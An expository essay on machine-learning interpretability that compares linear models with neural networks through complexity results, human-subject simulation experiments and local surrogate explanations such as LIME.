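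Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied how far this can mislead people. They compared networks by checking which pairs of inputs produced similar activations, a common method in machine learning and neuroscience. Two networks with more units than they needed could compute exactly the same function and still have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity, while networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated patterns.

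This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to infer a network's function from its activations, but less serious for someone studying one particular network, whose weights are fixed. Training also narrows the range of possible weights. Many training methods penalise large weights, which pushes each unit towards a balance between its incoming and outgoing weights, and Theiss and colleagues found conditions under which choosing the smallest weights leaves only one pattern of similarity.

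Trained language models contain redundant parts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have found many independent clusters of components doing the same thing. They have also switched off part of a model and seen other components take over its function. So if disabling a component doesn't change the output, that doesn't show the component was unused.

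### One activation, several concepts

In the two-unit network, a reader can describe each activation in terms of age and BMI. In a large network, a single unit may have high activations for things that seem unrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such units polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the unit's activation affects the model's behaviour for more than one of the concepts the unit responds to.

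The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, or separate activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two concepts and one activation. Suppose that 1% of texts are in French, that 1% mention a dog, and that the two are independent. The activation is 1 for a French text, −1 for one that mentions a dog, and 0 for one that is neither. A later unit can recover "French" by computing max(0, activation), and another can recover "dog" with max(0, −activation). They fail only when a French text mentions a dog, which happens once in 10,000 texts, because 1 and −1 cancel to 0, the value for a text that is neither. A network that used the activation for French alone would miss the dog in one text out of 100.

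Sharing one activation between two concepts is useful because the concepts are rare, and it works only because the later units are nonlinear. The best linear readout of that activation accounts for just half of the variance in either concept, however rare they are.

In larger layers, a concept may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many activations, rather than to one unit. A person who read the activations one at a time could easily miss such a combination. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known example from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, an internal feature that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and for pictures of the bridge. When researchers amplified this feature, the model brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions. Barez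 and colleagues also point out that a network can use concepts for which people have no word.

Polysemantic units don't prove that superposition is happening. One unit might compute the sum of two concepts and another their difference. Both would be polysemantic, but there would be as many units as concepts, and adding and subtracting the activations would recover the concepts exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the concepts' directions overlap and whether the concepts can still be recovered, not by how single units behave.

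The evidence for superposition is strongest in very small networks, which researchers have trained and fully inspected. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which gave the idea its current form, predicted the mixture of clean and polysemantic units that people find in real networks. It describes some of its results as likely to carry over to real networks, but is much less certain about the geometry. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites stronger evidence from a real network, Claude 3 Sonnet, from which researchers extracted millions of internal features, far more than the number of dimensions it has.

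That many directions can't all be at right angles in so small a space. But the argument for superposition also depends on the directions being millions of distinct concepts that the model uses, and the sparse autoencoders used to extract them can split one concept into several. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Superposition is probably common in large language models, but the number of directions found is weak evidence of how much of it there is. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

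### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Someone who can't read the weights might instead use a computer to answer specific questions about the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how much computation it takes to answer such questions. The models have yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. The linear ones are perceptrons, which output yes when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. A logistic regression that outputs yes at a probability of 0.5 or more follows the same kind of rule.

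Suppose a bank gives a loan applicant 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for a long credit history and 1 for being an existing customer, and approves the loan at 4 points. An applicant with everything except the credit history has 6 points. A single change could reverse the approval, since losing the job would leave 3 points. The job and the home guarantee approval whatever the other features are, because they are worth 5 points by themselves. Researchers call such a set of features a sufficient reason. For any linear classifier, a computer can find both the smallest number of changes that would reverse a decision and a sufficient reason for it by ranking the features by how strongly each one supports the decision.

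This method fails for networks. The network max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) has two units and outputs 1 when exactly one of the features a and b is present. For an applicant with neither feature, adding either one reverses the decision but adding both does not, which no ranking of single features can capture.

Computer scientists call a problem easy, or solvable in polynomial time, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every combination is not easy in this sense, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the work, and 50 features have more than a quadrillion combinations. The harder classes are these:

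- NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, it can run the network on an application with three changes and see whether the decision reverses. The hardest problems in the class are NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all.
- coNP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample, such as an application that matches a supposed sufficient reason but gets a different decision.
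- Σ₂ᵖ combines the two. The computer has to find a set of features and also rule out every counterexample to it.
- #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are.

Barceló and colleagues obtained these results:

| Question about one decision | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
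| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the rest get a yes? | #P-complete | easy | #P-complete |

The labels in the table mean that no fast method exists for the hard cases, assuming these classes are in fact harder, which is a standard but unproved assumption. Linear classifiers do better than networks on the first three questions. Between linear classifiers and trees, neither does better overall.

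The counting question is hard for both linear classifiers and networks. In the loan example, it is easy to work out that seven of the eight possible applicants with a steady job get a loan, but nobody knows an exact method for all linear classifiers that stays fast as the number of features grows. However, a computer can quickly estimate the count for a linear classifier to any desired accuracy, which it can't do for networks in general. It can also find the exact count quickly if the classifier's coefficients are modest whole numbers. Depth seems to matter too, since finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, under a further assumption and for networks whose weights have limited precision.

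Later work has mostly found more obstacles for networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the inputs are continuous measurements such as age, according to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025). Allowing a few exceptions can make a reason shorter and easier for a person to use, but it is harder for a computer to find, because checking each candidate now involves counting. In an example from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran's *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a guarantee of approval might need six conditions, while two of them, on income and debt, would be enough for 98% of matching applicants. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues had already shown in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) that, unless P = NP, fast methods can't even get reasonably close to the smallest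 such set of conditions for network-like classifiers.

Some explanations are hard to compute even for linear models. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that finding the exact size of the smallest set with exceptions is intractable for them too, although a relaxed version of the problem has a fast approximation. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that checking whether a set of features settles the decision for every applicant is coNP-hard even for a linear classifier. For one applicant, the computer only has to check the worst case for the remaining features, but for all applicants it has to find out whether any combination of values for the fixed features comes close enough to the threshold for the others to change the decision. For additive models, Bassan (2025) shows in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty depends on the type of input,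 the kind of curve and the task.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, looked for a set of features that usually settles the decision, on average over a fixed dataset, and from which nothing can be removed. A computer can find such a set quickly, even for a neural network. Adding a feature never lowers the average probability that the decision stays the same, so the computer can start with all the features and discard them one by one. For a single applicant, adding a feature can lower that probability, and finding such a set is NP-hard.

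All of these questions are about the function, so their answers don't depend on the order or scale of a network's units. The results support the common view that linear models are easier to explain, but only in a limited sense. Hardness results describe the worst case in a class of models, and a person could still answer every question about the two-unit network by hand. The results also measure a computer's effort, not a person's. A computer could find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier with 100,000 features in moments, but no applicant would learn much from a reason with 4,000 features. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only worst cases and single decisions, and they don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

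### Where networks have the advantage

An explanation in terms of features is useful only if the features mean something. If a bank's linear model uses anonymous components, a computer can quickly find the smallest change that would get an applicant a loan, but the applicant won't know how to make it. Lipton's point about raw inputs is strongest in this case, because a network that reads income and debt directly may take far longer to analyse, but the answer will be in those terms. The advantage is smaller for images because their raw inputs are pixels, and a sufficient reason made up of 400 pixels would mean little to most people.

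A small network can also be easier to follow than a very large linear model, such as the million-feature diabetes model. The two-unit network has only nine numbers, and its four formulas describe everything it does, while few people could hold even 5,000 coefficients in mind.

Researchers can also examine a network's intermediate activations. Lipton describes researchers who altered an image to strengthen certain activations in an image classifier. Dog faces appeared all over the image, probably because the training data contained so many animals. Others reconstructed an input image quite accurately from activations deep inside a network, which showed how much information about the image those activations retained. In networks trained on text, people have listed the words whose activations are closest to those of a given word. These methods can't be used on a linear model because it has no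 intermediate activations.

Some units are readable too. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2014 found that early layers of an image network detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Others soon found units in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. More recent work suggests that activations in the widest layers of language models are easier to interpret than those in other layers. The early researchers mostly picked units by hand and described what they saw, so their examples are better evidence that some units are readable than that most are.

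## How well do people predict what each kind of model will do?

Complexity theory measures how much computation it takes to explain a model, not how well a person understands it. Researchers usually test understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do. Most of these experiments use small models, and people work through a network's own weights in only one of the experiments described here.

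### Two kinds of prediction

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Someone given the blood pressure formula and a 60-year-old patient with a BMI of 30 should answer 150. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output for one input and reasons about a change. For the same patient, they might work out that lowering the BMI to 26 would lower the output to 146, or that a BMI of 20 would bring it down to 140.

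*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why someone might need both skills. A defence lawyer may want to check that a client's risk score is correct, and then argue that a small difference in the client's record would have changed it.

Raw accuracy can be misleading. People who guess a yes-or-no output will be right about half the time, and an explanation can give the answer away. If a screen shows how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down, a person can add up the pushes and name the output without knowing anything else about the model. Some researchers therefore show explanations only during a training phase and remove them for the test. Others measure how much an explanation improves accuracy. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor answer once without the explanation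 and once with it. The predictors can be people or language models, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

### Working through a model by hand

Slack's group came closest to testing simulatability in Lipton's sense. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The models used two to five features of invented data, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

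The researchers showed the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, participants used a worksheet to multiply each input by its coefficient, add up the results, and put the total into the formula for the probability. They answered yes if the probability was at least 0.5. The worksheet for the network repeated these steps for every unit, with one page per layer. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for redoing them.

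The analysis covered the 930 people who passed an addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly:

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing would have produced about 465 correct answers on each task. People gave 499 correct answers for the network on changed inputs, which was not clearly better than guessing after a correction for 28 statistical tests. On the original inputs, people did significantly better than chance with all three models, and the gap of 36 people between regression and the network was not significant. The correction was strict, and without it that gap would have been borderline.

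Slack and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because the two worksheets were similar. Each broke a model into multiplications and additions, which a participant could carry out without knowing what kind of model it was. The network took more steps. With two inputs, a logistic regression needs two multiplications, while the example network printed in the paper needs 18. More steps create more chances for error, but many errors don't change the answer when it is only yes or no.

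The extra steps took time, and some people spent more than half an hour on a network. The researchers suspect participants kept going because they feared losing their pay. A busy lawyer would probably have given up. Lipton's definition requires a person to finish in reasonable time, so the network was less simulatable than the regression, even though the accuracy was similar.

The worksheets gave much less help with the changed input. For the regression, a person could take the old total and add the coefficient times the change. A change to a network's input passes through several units, some of which may switch on or off. There are shortcuts, but a person has to spot them. In the paper's example, an input changes from −85 to −89. In the earlier calculations, all three units in the second layer were at zero, one because its incoming weights were zero and the others because their sums were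 at least 85 below zero. A change this small can't raise any of them above zero, so the answer stays the same. Participants spent much less time on this task than on the first, which suggests they were judging the effect of the change rather than repeating the whole calculation.

People did best with trees on both tasks, probably in part because following a flow chart requires comparisons rather than multiplication. The amount of work also varied by input. The researchers counted 17 elementary operations for one input to a tree and 32 for another input to the same tree. For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but no tree or regression took that many, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model being a network from the effect of the calculation being long.

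### Predicting without a worksheet

Outside an experiment, people rarely get a worksheet, and they may not do the arithmetic even when they could. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while another used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients and a short description of the model in plain English, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers fitted the models and chose the apartments so that the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded predictions. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the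 model was presented.

In the first experiment, people studied ten apartments along with the model's predictions and the real prices, and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. The apartments sold for about $1.2 million on average. For ordinary apartments, the average errors in guessing the model's prediction were:

| | Coefficients shown | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
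| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Showing people two coefficients helped a great deal, but showing them eight did not. A later analysis found that the group shown eight did worse than the other three groups combined. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern. The eight-feature model could be simulated on paper with only eight multiplications and some addition, but people who estimated at a glance evidently couldn't use this.

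A linear model of text has far more features than that. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a logistic regression with a feature for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural network released by Google in 2018 that reads words in context. The regression classified 87.8% of reviews correctly and BERT 89.8%. People can identify fake reviews only about 60% of the time, so participants had few useful expectations of their own.

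The 173 participants first guessed how a model would classify a review. Some then saw an explanation that highlighted the most important words in colour. People who saw the coefficients of the logistic regression guessed its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no explanation. Without an explanation, people guessed BERT's output correctly 57.1% of the time. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so this isn't good evidence that BERT was easier to predict, but there was no sign that the linear model was easier either. A person might learn that "my" and "family" push the prediction towards fake and still be unable to add up the effects of all the other words.

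### How people use weights and rules

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud as they predicted the output of a small neural network. The network used six features to judge either the quality of a wine or whether a mushroom was edible. The students saw a simpler model that imitated the network, either a linear model or a decision tree, rather than the network's own weights.

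Some students with the linear model multiplied and added roughly, leaving out the smaller terms. One ignored two chemical measurements because their contributions were "just fractions". Others didn't multiply, but looked at whether each value was high or low and whether its coefficient was positive or negative, and formed an impression of the balance. Students with the tree followed its branches. The researchers counted seven strategies, including ways of looking for changes that would alter an output.

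They then ran a larger experiment with 340 people and 27,600 trials. The results describe only people who could already read the displays, because another 300 people failed a short test on reading them and were left out. Neither kind of explanation was better overall. On the mushroom data, with the explanation in view, people using the tree predicted 78.7% of the network's outputs and people using the linear model predicted 65.6%. On the wine data, without the explanation in view, people using the linear model predicted 72.3% and people using the tree predicted 63.9%.

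The researchers point out that the mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships and a slightly smaller tree. This is a reason to be cautious about the large lead for trees in the worksheet experiment, where every model fitted the invented data perfectly.

When the tree was hidden, its users' accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets, while users of the linear model did about as well from memory as with the coefficients in front of them. Using a tree from memory requires remembering which feature comes next and the exact number at which each split occurs. With a linear model, it may be enough to remember that alcohol counts strongly in favour of a wine and acidity against it.

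### Finding a change that alters the output

After guessing, the participants in the hotel review experiment had to edit the review to make the model less confident in its answer. They couldn't change what the review said about the stay, though they could replace "My husband and I" with "We". They had three minutes per review and saw the model's confidence change as they typed. Most groups also saw highlights in the training rounds, but no group saw them in the test rounds, which came after every two training rounds.

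For the linear model, the highlights showed its coefficients. For BERT, the researchers compared several methods. LIME fits a small linear model to BERT's behaviour around a single review. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from a blank reference input to the real review. Two other groups saw highlights from a single linear model trained on about 13,700 other reviews to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each answer.

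| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Answers reversed in training | Answers reversed in test | Fall in confidence in test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, coefficients | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
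| BERT, imitating linear model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, imitating linear model and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation reliably improved the guesses. The linear model's coefficients helped people reverse its answers while the highlights were visible, but almost all of this advantage disappeared when the highlights were removed. In the test rounds, people who had seen the coefficients reduced the model's confidence by three points more than those who hadn't. The paper's text reports this difference as statistically significant, but the interval in its results table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so the evidence is weak.

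The word list had a much clearer effect. After seeing it, people reversed 31.6% of BERT's answers without help, compared with 12.4% for people who saw no explanation. This may be because a list applies to every review, whereas highlights show only what mattered in one review. No group received a list for the linear model, so we can't tell from this experiment which model would be easier to manipulate with equally good help.

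People in the LIME group also followed the highlights without benefiting from them. About two thirds of the first words they replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth, yet they did no better than the group without explanations. Arora and colleagues argue that editing is a more fine-grained test than guessing, because a person may learn a few of the model's associations without knowing how they combine. That seems right, but it also means that success at editing is evidence of only partial understanding.

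In *Rules or Weights?*, participants had to alter the network's output by changing a single feature. One student in the think-aloud study, using the linear explanation, worked out that the total had to fall by 290. The coefficient for height was 90, so the height had to fall by a little over three. Others found a branching point in the tree and changed the feature's value enough to cross it, or repeated a change they had made before.

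On the wine data, people in the larger experiment succeeded in 43.6% of trials with the linear model and 26.8% with the tree. On the mushroom data, success rates did not differ significantly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder than forward ones. That may be true, but these percentages don't prove it, because guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question and has no such baseline when a person must pick a feature and a new value. The researchers also scored each change by its effect on the network, so a change that was exactly right for the imitating model could count as a failure.

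### Spotting a model's mistakes

People hope that seeing how a model works will help users notice when it goes wrong. The apartment experiments tested this with a weakness in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom. At the end of the first experiment, participants had to price a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was far too high.

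People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction. With two features, their average estimate was $1.48 million, compared with $1.36 million for people who couldn't see the coefficients. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. For another unusual apartment, which was real, people who saw the coefficients gave less accurate prices than people who didn't, and people who had no model at all were the most accurate.

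The second experiment gave similar results. But in the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at catching the errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the difference.

The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own price. Those who could see the coefficients correctly guessed that the prediction would be high, which gave them a high anchor. The others wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a better starting point for their own price.

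The second reason was information overload. People looking at coefficients may have paid less attention to the apartment. In the third experiment, people considered each apartment before they saw the model.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and left out the step in which people guessed its prediction. Half of the participants saw a message warning them when an apartment was unusual. Their average estimates for the two unusual apartments were:

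| | Coefficients shown | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

People who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference between the groups when they got one. Nobody had made a guess to anchor on, so that kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the warning supports the idea that people had overlooked the strange layout, though the researchers didn't measure attention directly. "Overload" seems too strong a word for the effect of seeing two coefficients, and "distraction" may be more accurate.

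The models did help people estimate the prices of ordinary apartments. In the first experiment, people who had a model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people who had none. People with a model would have done even better by copying its predictions. But those who could see a model's two coefficients didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than those who were given an eight-feature model with its workings hidden.

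### Choosing the better model

Someone who understands two models might also be able to tell which is more accurate. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested this with 796 people and models that predicted Airbnb prices. In each pair, the researchers trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. They then tested both in New York, where the Los Angeles model was less accurate. Participants saw bar charts of each model's most important features and chose the model they thought would be more accurate.

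Some of the bar charts came from two kinds of linear regression, ridge and lasso. Both discourage large coefficients, and lasso also sets some of them to exactly zero. Other charts came from SHAP, which divides a prediction of a more complex model among its features. A fourth group saw random numbers, as a placebo. The researchers also used two versions of the data, a dense one with 19 numerical features and a sparse one with eight more, most of them yes-or-no features. The percentages of correct choices were:

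| Data | SHAP | Placebo | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 52.6% | 49.5% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Sparse | 69.5% | 60.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Both together | 61.6% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 50.9% |

The placebo did as well as lasso overall, and better than ridge. Its random numbers contain no information about which model is better, so they can't explain the 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them, although the instructions told them not to rely on that. This would have given the right answer in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which matches the placebo results almost exactly.

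On the sparse data, people shown SHAP explanations did almost 20 percentage points better than chance but only about nine points better than the placebo group, so a comparison with chance alone could have overstated SHAP's benefit. On the same data, people shown the ridge model's real coefficients did more than 13 points worse than the placebo group, perhaps because the coefficients drew them away from a crude rule that happened to work. The number of features shown made no detectable difference. Choosing the more accurate model is a different task from predicting one model's output, so these results don't contradict the finding that people predict a two-feature model best. They suggest that people who can predict a simple model may still be unable to judge how accurate it is.

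### Incorrect and misread explanations

When an explanation fails to help, it may be wrong, or people may be misreading it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct an explanation was. They showed 200 people jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) among random bumps of similar size. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that had decided the class, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. People practised on 20 curves with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

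The researchers invented the rule that assigned the classes instead of using a real model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be and could shift the band away from the right place by fixed amounts. Average accuracy was 69.0% when the band was in the right place, 62.5% when it overlapped the right place by 85%, 54.4% at 70% overlap, and 52.5% at 55%. The last two are close to guessing. The difference between the first two was too uncertain to show whether a slightly wrong explanation lowers accuracy.

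These averages hide a split between people who predicted very well and people who did little better than chance, even with a perfect explanation. As the band moved away from the right place, fewer people did well, and at 70% overlap or less nobody got more than 75% right. People's sense of understanding fell much less, so asking them whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing them. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had a perfect explanation.

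Some people tried to read the explanation on its own. When Baer's group asked what pattern the AI had used, 23 of the 200 participants mentioned only the coloured band, not the curve underneath. In *CoAX* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim watched 20 students predict an AI's decisions from five features and found a similar habit. Some saw how important each feature was but not which way it pushed the decision. One decided that a wine was type 1 whenever acidity was more important than alcohol, whatever their values. This rule is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value.

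When the bars also showed direction, all the students who saw them settled on adding up the pushes. This is a sensible way to read the chart, but it reveals the model's answer. A student who does it correctly can read the chart, but may have learned very little about how the model would treat another wine.

### Does doing the arithmetic amount to understanding?

A person can complete a worksheet correctly without knowing how the model behaves, so the task with changed inputs is the more informative half of the worksheet experiment. In that task, 62% of people were right about the logistic regression and 54% about the network, a statistically significant difference. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people find a linear model easier to understand than a network of comparable size. However, the gap is modest, the models were tiny, and people still had their earlier calculations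 in front of them.

Arithmetic may not be the best way to predict a model. *Rules or Weights?* fitted a computer simulation of human memory and effort to each participant. On the wine data, simulated people who judged by signs and rough sizes were right 73.3% of the time, while those who attempted approximate arithmetic were right 48.1%. On the mushroom data, where the numbers were easier to handle, arithmetic was more accurate, at 62.7% compared with 52.8%. These figures are only indirect evidence because they describe simulated people, but they fit what the students said. One student found the exact calculation too complicated whenever the total was close to the dividing line.

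Reading a model's coefficients can help people discover how it behaves, but they still have to think of cases worth trying. The researchers who ran the apartment experiments saw from their model's coefficients that it would overvalue bathrooms if everything else stayed the same, and they used this to design some of the unusual apartments. Most participants who saw the same coefficients didn't use them this way. They had only a few minutes to price a list of apartments, while the researchers had time, training and a reason to look for a flaw.

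People can also predict a model well without being able to describe it. In the experiment with the curves, 23 of the 51 people who had a perfect explanation classified at least 80% of the test curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could say that the AI was looking at peaks and valleys. Nine named the wrong pattern, and two said they had found none or described only the coloured band. Of the 14 people who stated the rule correctly, 12 also predicted well. Baer and colleagues suggest that some people may have learned to use the coloured band without forming an accurate idea of the rule, while others may have recognised the pattern but been unable to put it into words. We can't distinguish these two groups from their answers to a single written question.

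## Can a linear model serve as the explanation of a neural network?

Some of the explanations in these experiments were linear models. The students who predicted a wine network's output saw the coefficients of a linear model that imitated it, and a linear imitation of BERT most helped people reverse BERT's answers. Researchers call such an imitation a surrogate model. An analyst who can't read a network's weights can fit a surrogate to its outputs, either around a single case or over a whole dataset, and read the surrogate's coefficients instead.

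### Fitting a line around one patient

The best-known method for explaining single predictions is LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It requires nothing from a model except its predictions, so it works on any kind of model.

The two-unit network predicted a blood pressure of 129 for a 30-year-old with a BMI of 25. To explain this, an analyst first creates altered versions of the patient. A real run would create thousands and alter both features, but five ages with the same BMI are enough to show the method. The analyst then gets the network's prediction for each version and gives the version a weight, which shrinks with its distance from the real patient:

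| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 132 | 129 | 126 | 133 | 140 |
| Weight | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The weights are $e^{-(d/10)^2}$, where $d$ is the difference in age from the real patient. Finally, the analyst finds the straight line with the smallest weighted squared error. Its slope is −0.25, close to the network's true slope of −0.3 at that point. For the 60-year-old with a BMI of 30, the same procedure with ages from 40 to 80 gives a slope of 0.71, and the true slope there is 0.7.

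So age lowers the prediction in one explanation and raises it in the other. Both explanations are roughly right about the patient they describe. A doctor who saw only the younger patient's explanation might wrongly conclude that the network generally predicts lower blood pressure with age.

The result also depends on how quickly the weights shrink. If the analyst gave all five versions in the table equal weight, the slope for the 30-year-old would be +0.2. The analyst has to choose how wide the neighbourhood should be, because nothing in the network determines it, and here that choice changes the sign of the coefficient.

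Ribeiro and colleagues write the general procedure as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the case, $f$ is the model, $z$ is an altered version of the case, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The formula selects the simple model $g$, from a class $G$ such as linear models, that best matches $f$ on the altered versions. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In the paper's examples, it excludes any model with more than a fixed number of non-zero coefficients, such as ten, so that a person can read the result.

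The symbol $z'$ stands for a simplified description of $z$. For a text, it records which of the original words remain, and for a photograph, which patches the software has left visible rather than greyed out. People can then read the explanation even if the network uses much less familiar quantities. But a surrogate can only use what the description contains. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches could explain. They also warn that no linear model will fit well if the function bends sharply near the case, and suggest measuring the fit on the altered versions and showing it to the user.

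### Different neighbourhoods, different coefficients

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and the plain slopes behind a saliency map, all amount to fitting a linear model to the network near the case being explained. The methods differ in which altered versions of the case they consider and how they measure the linear model's error.

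These differences matter even when the model is linear. For the formula 90 + 0.5 × age + 1.0 × BMI, methods that add small random changes to the features recover the coefficients, 0.5 and 1.0. For a 60-year-old patient with a BMI of 30, methods that set features to zero return each coefficient multiplied by the patient's value, which gives 30 for both age and BMI. A reader who took that 30 for the effect of one more year of age would be wrong by a factor of 60.

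The standard LIME software for tables of measurements instead sorts each feature into bands, by default quarters of the data, and records only whether each altered version of a case falls in the same band as the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that this loses the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the function's slope. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are still proportional to the model's own, but an unlucky choice of bands can reduce one to zero. Suppose three age bands have average ages of 30, 50 and 70. For a 50-year-old, LIME in effect compares the middle band's average with the average of the other two, which is also 50. Age therefore gets a coefficient of zero, although the formula adds half a unit for every year.

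Han and colleagues also proved that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model can be accurate everywhere. However well it fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as that of the best single linear model over the whole range of inputs. In the two-unit network, the formula 123 − 0.3 × age + 0.6 × BMI is exact around the 30-year-old, but for the 60-year-old it gives 123, while the network predicts 153.

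### How far does a local explanation reach?

People usually want an explanation of one prediction to tell them something about others. A patient who learns that BMI raised their prediction will want to know how the prediction would change if they lost weight. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied when it is safe to draw conclusions about other predictions from an explanation of one.

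They start with the set of functions the model might be, given everything a person already knows about it. The prediction rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other cases, it excludes some pattern of predictions that the prediction alone allowed.

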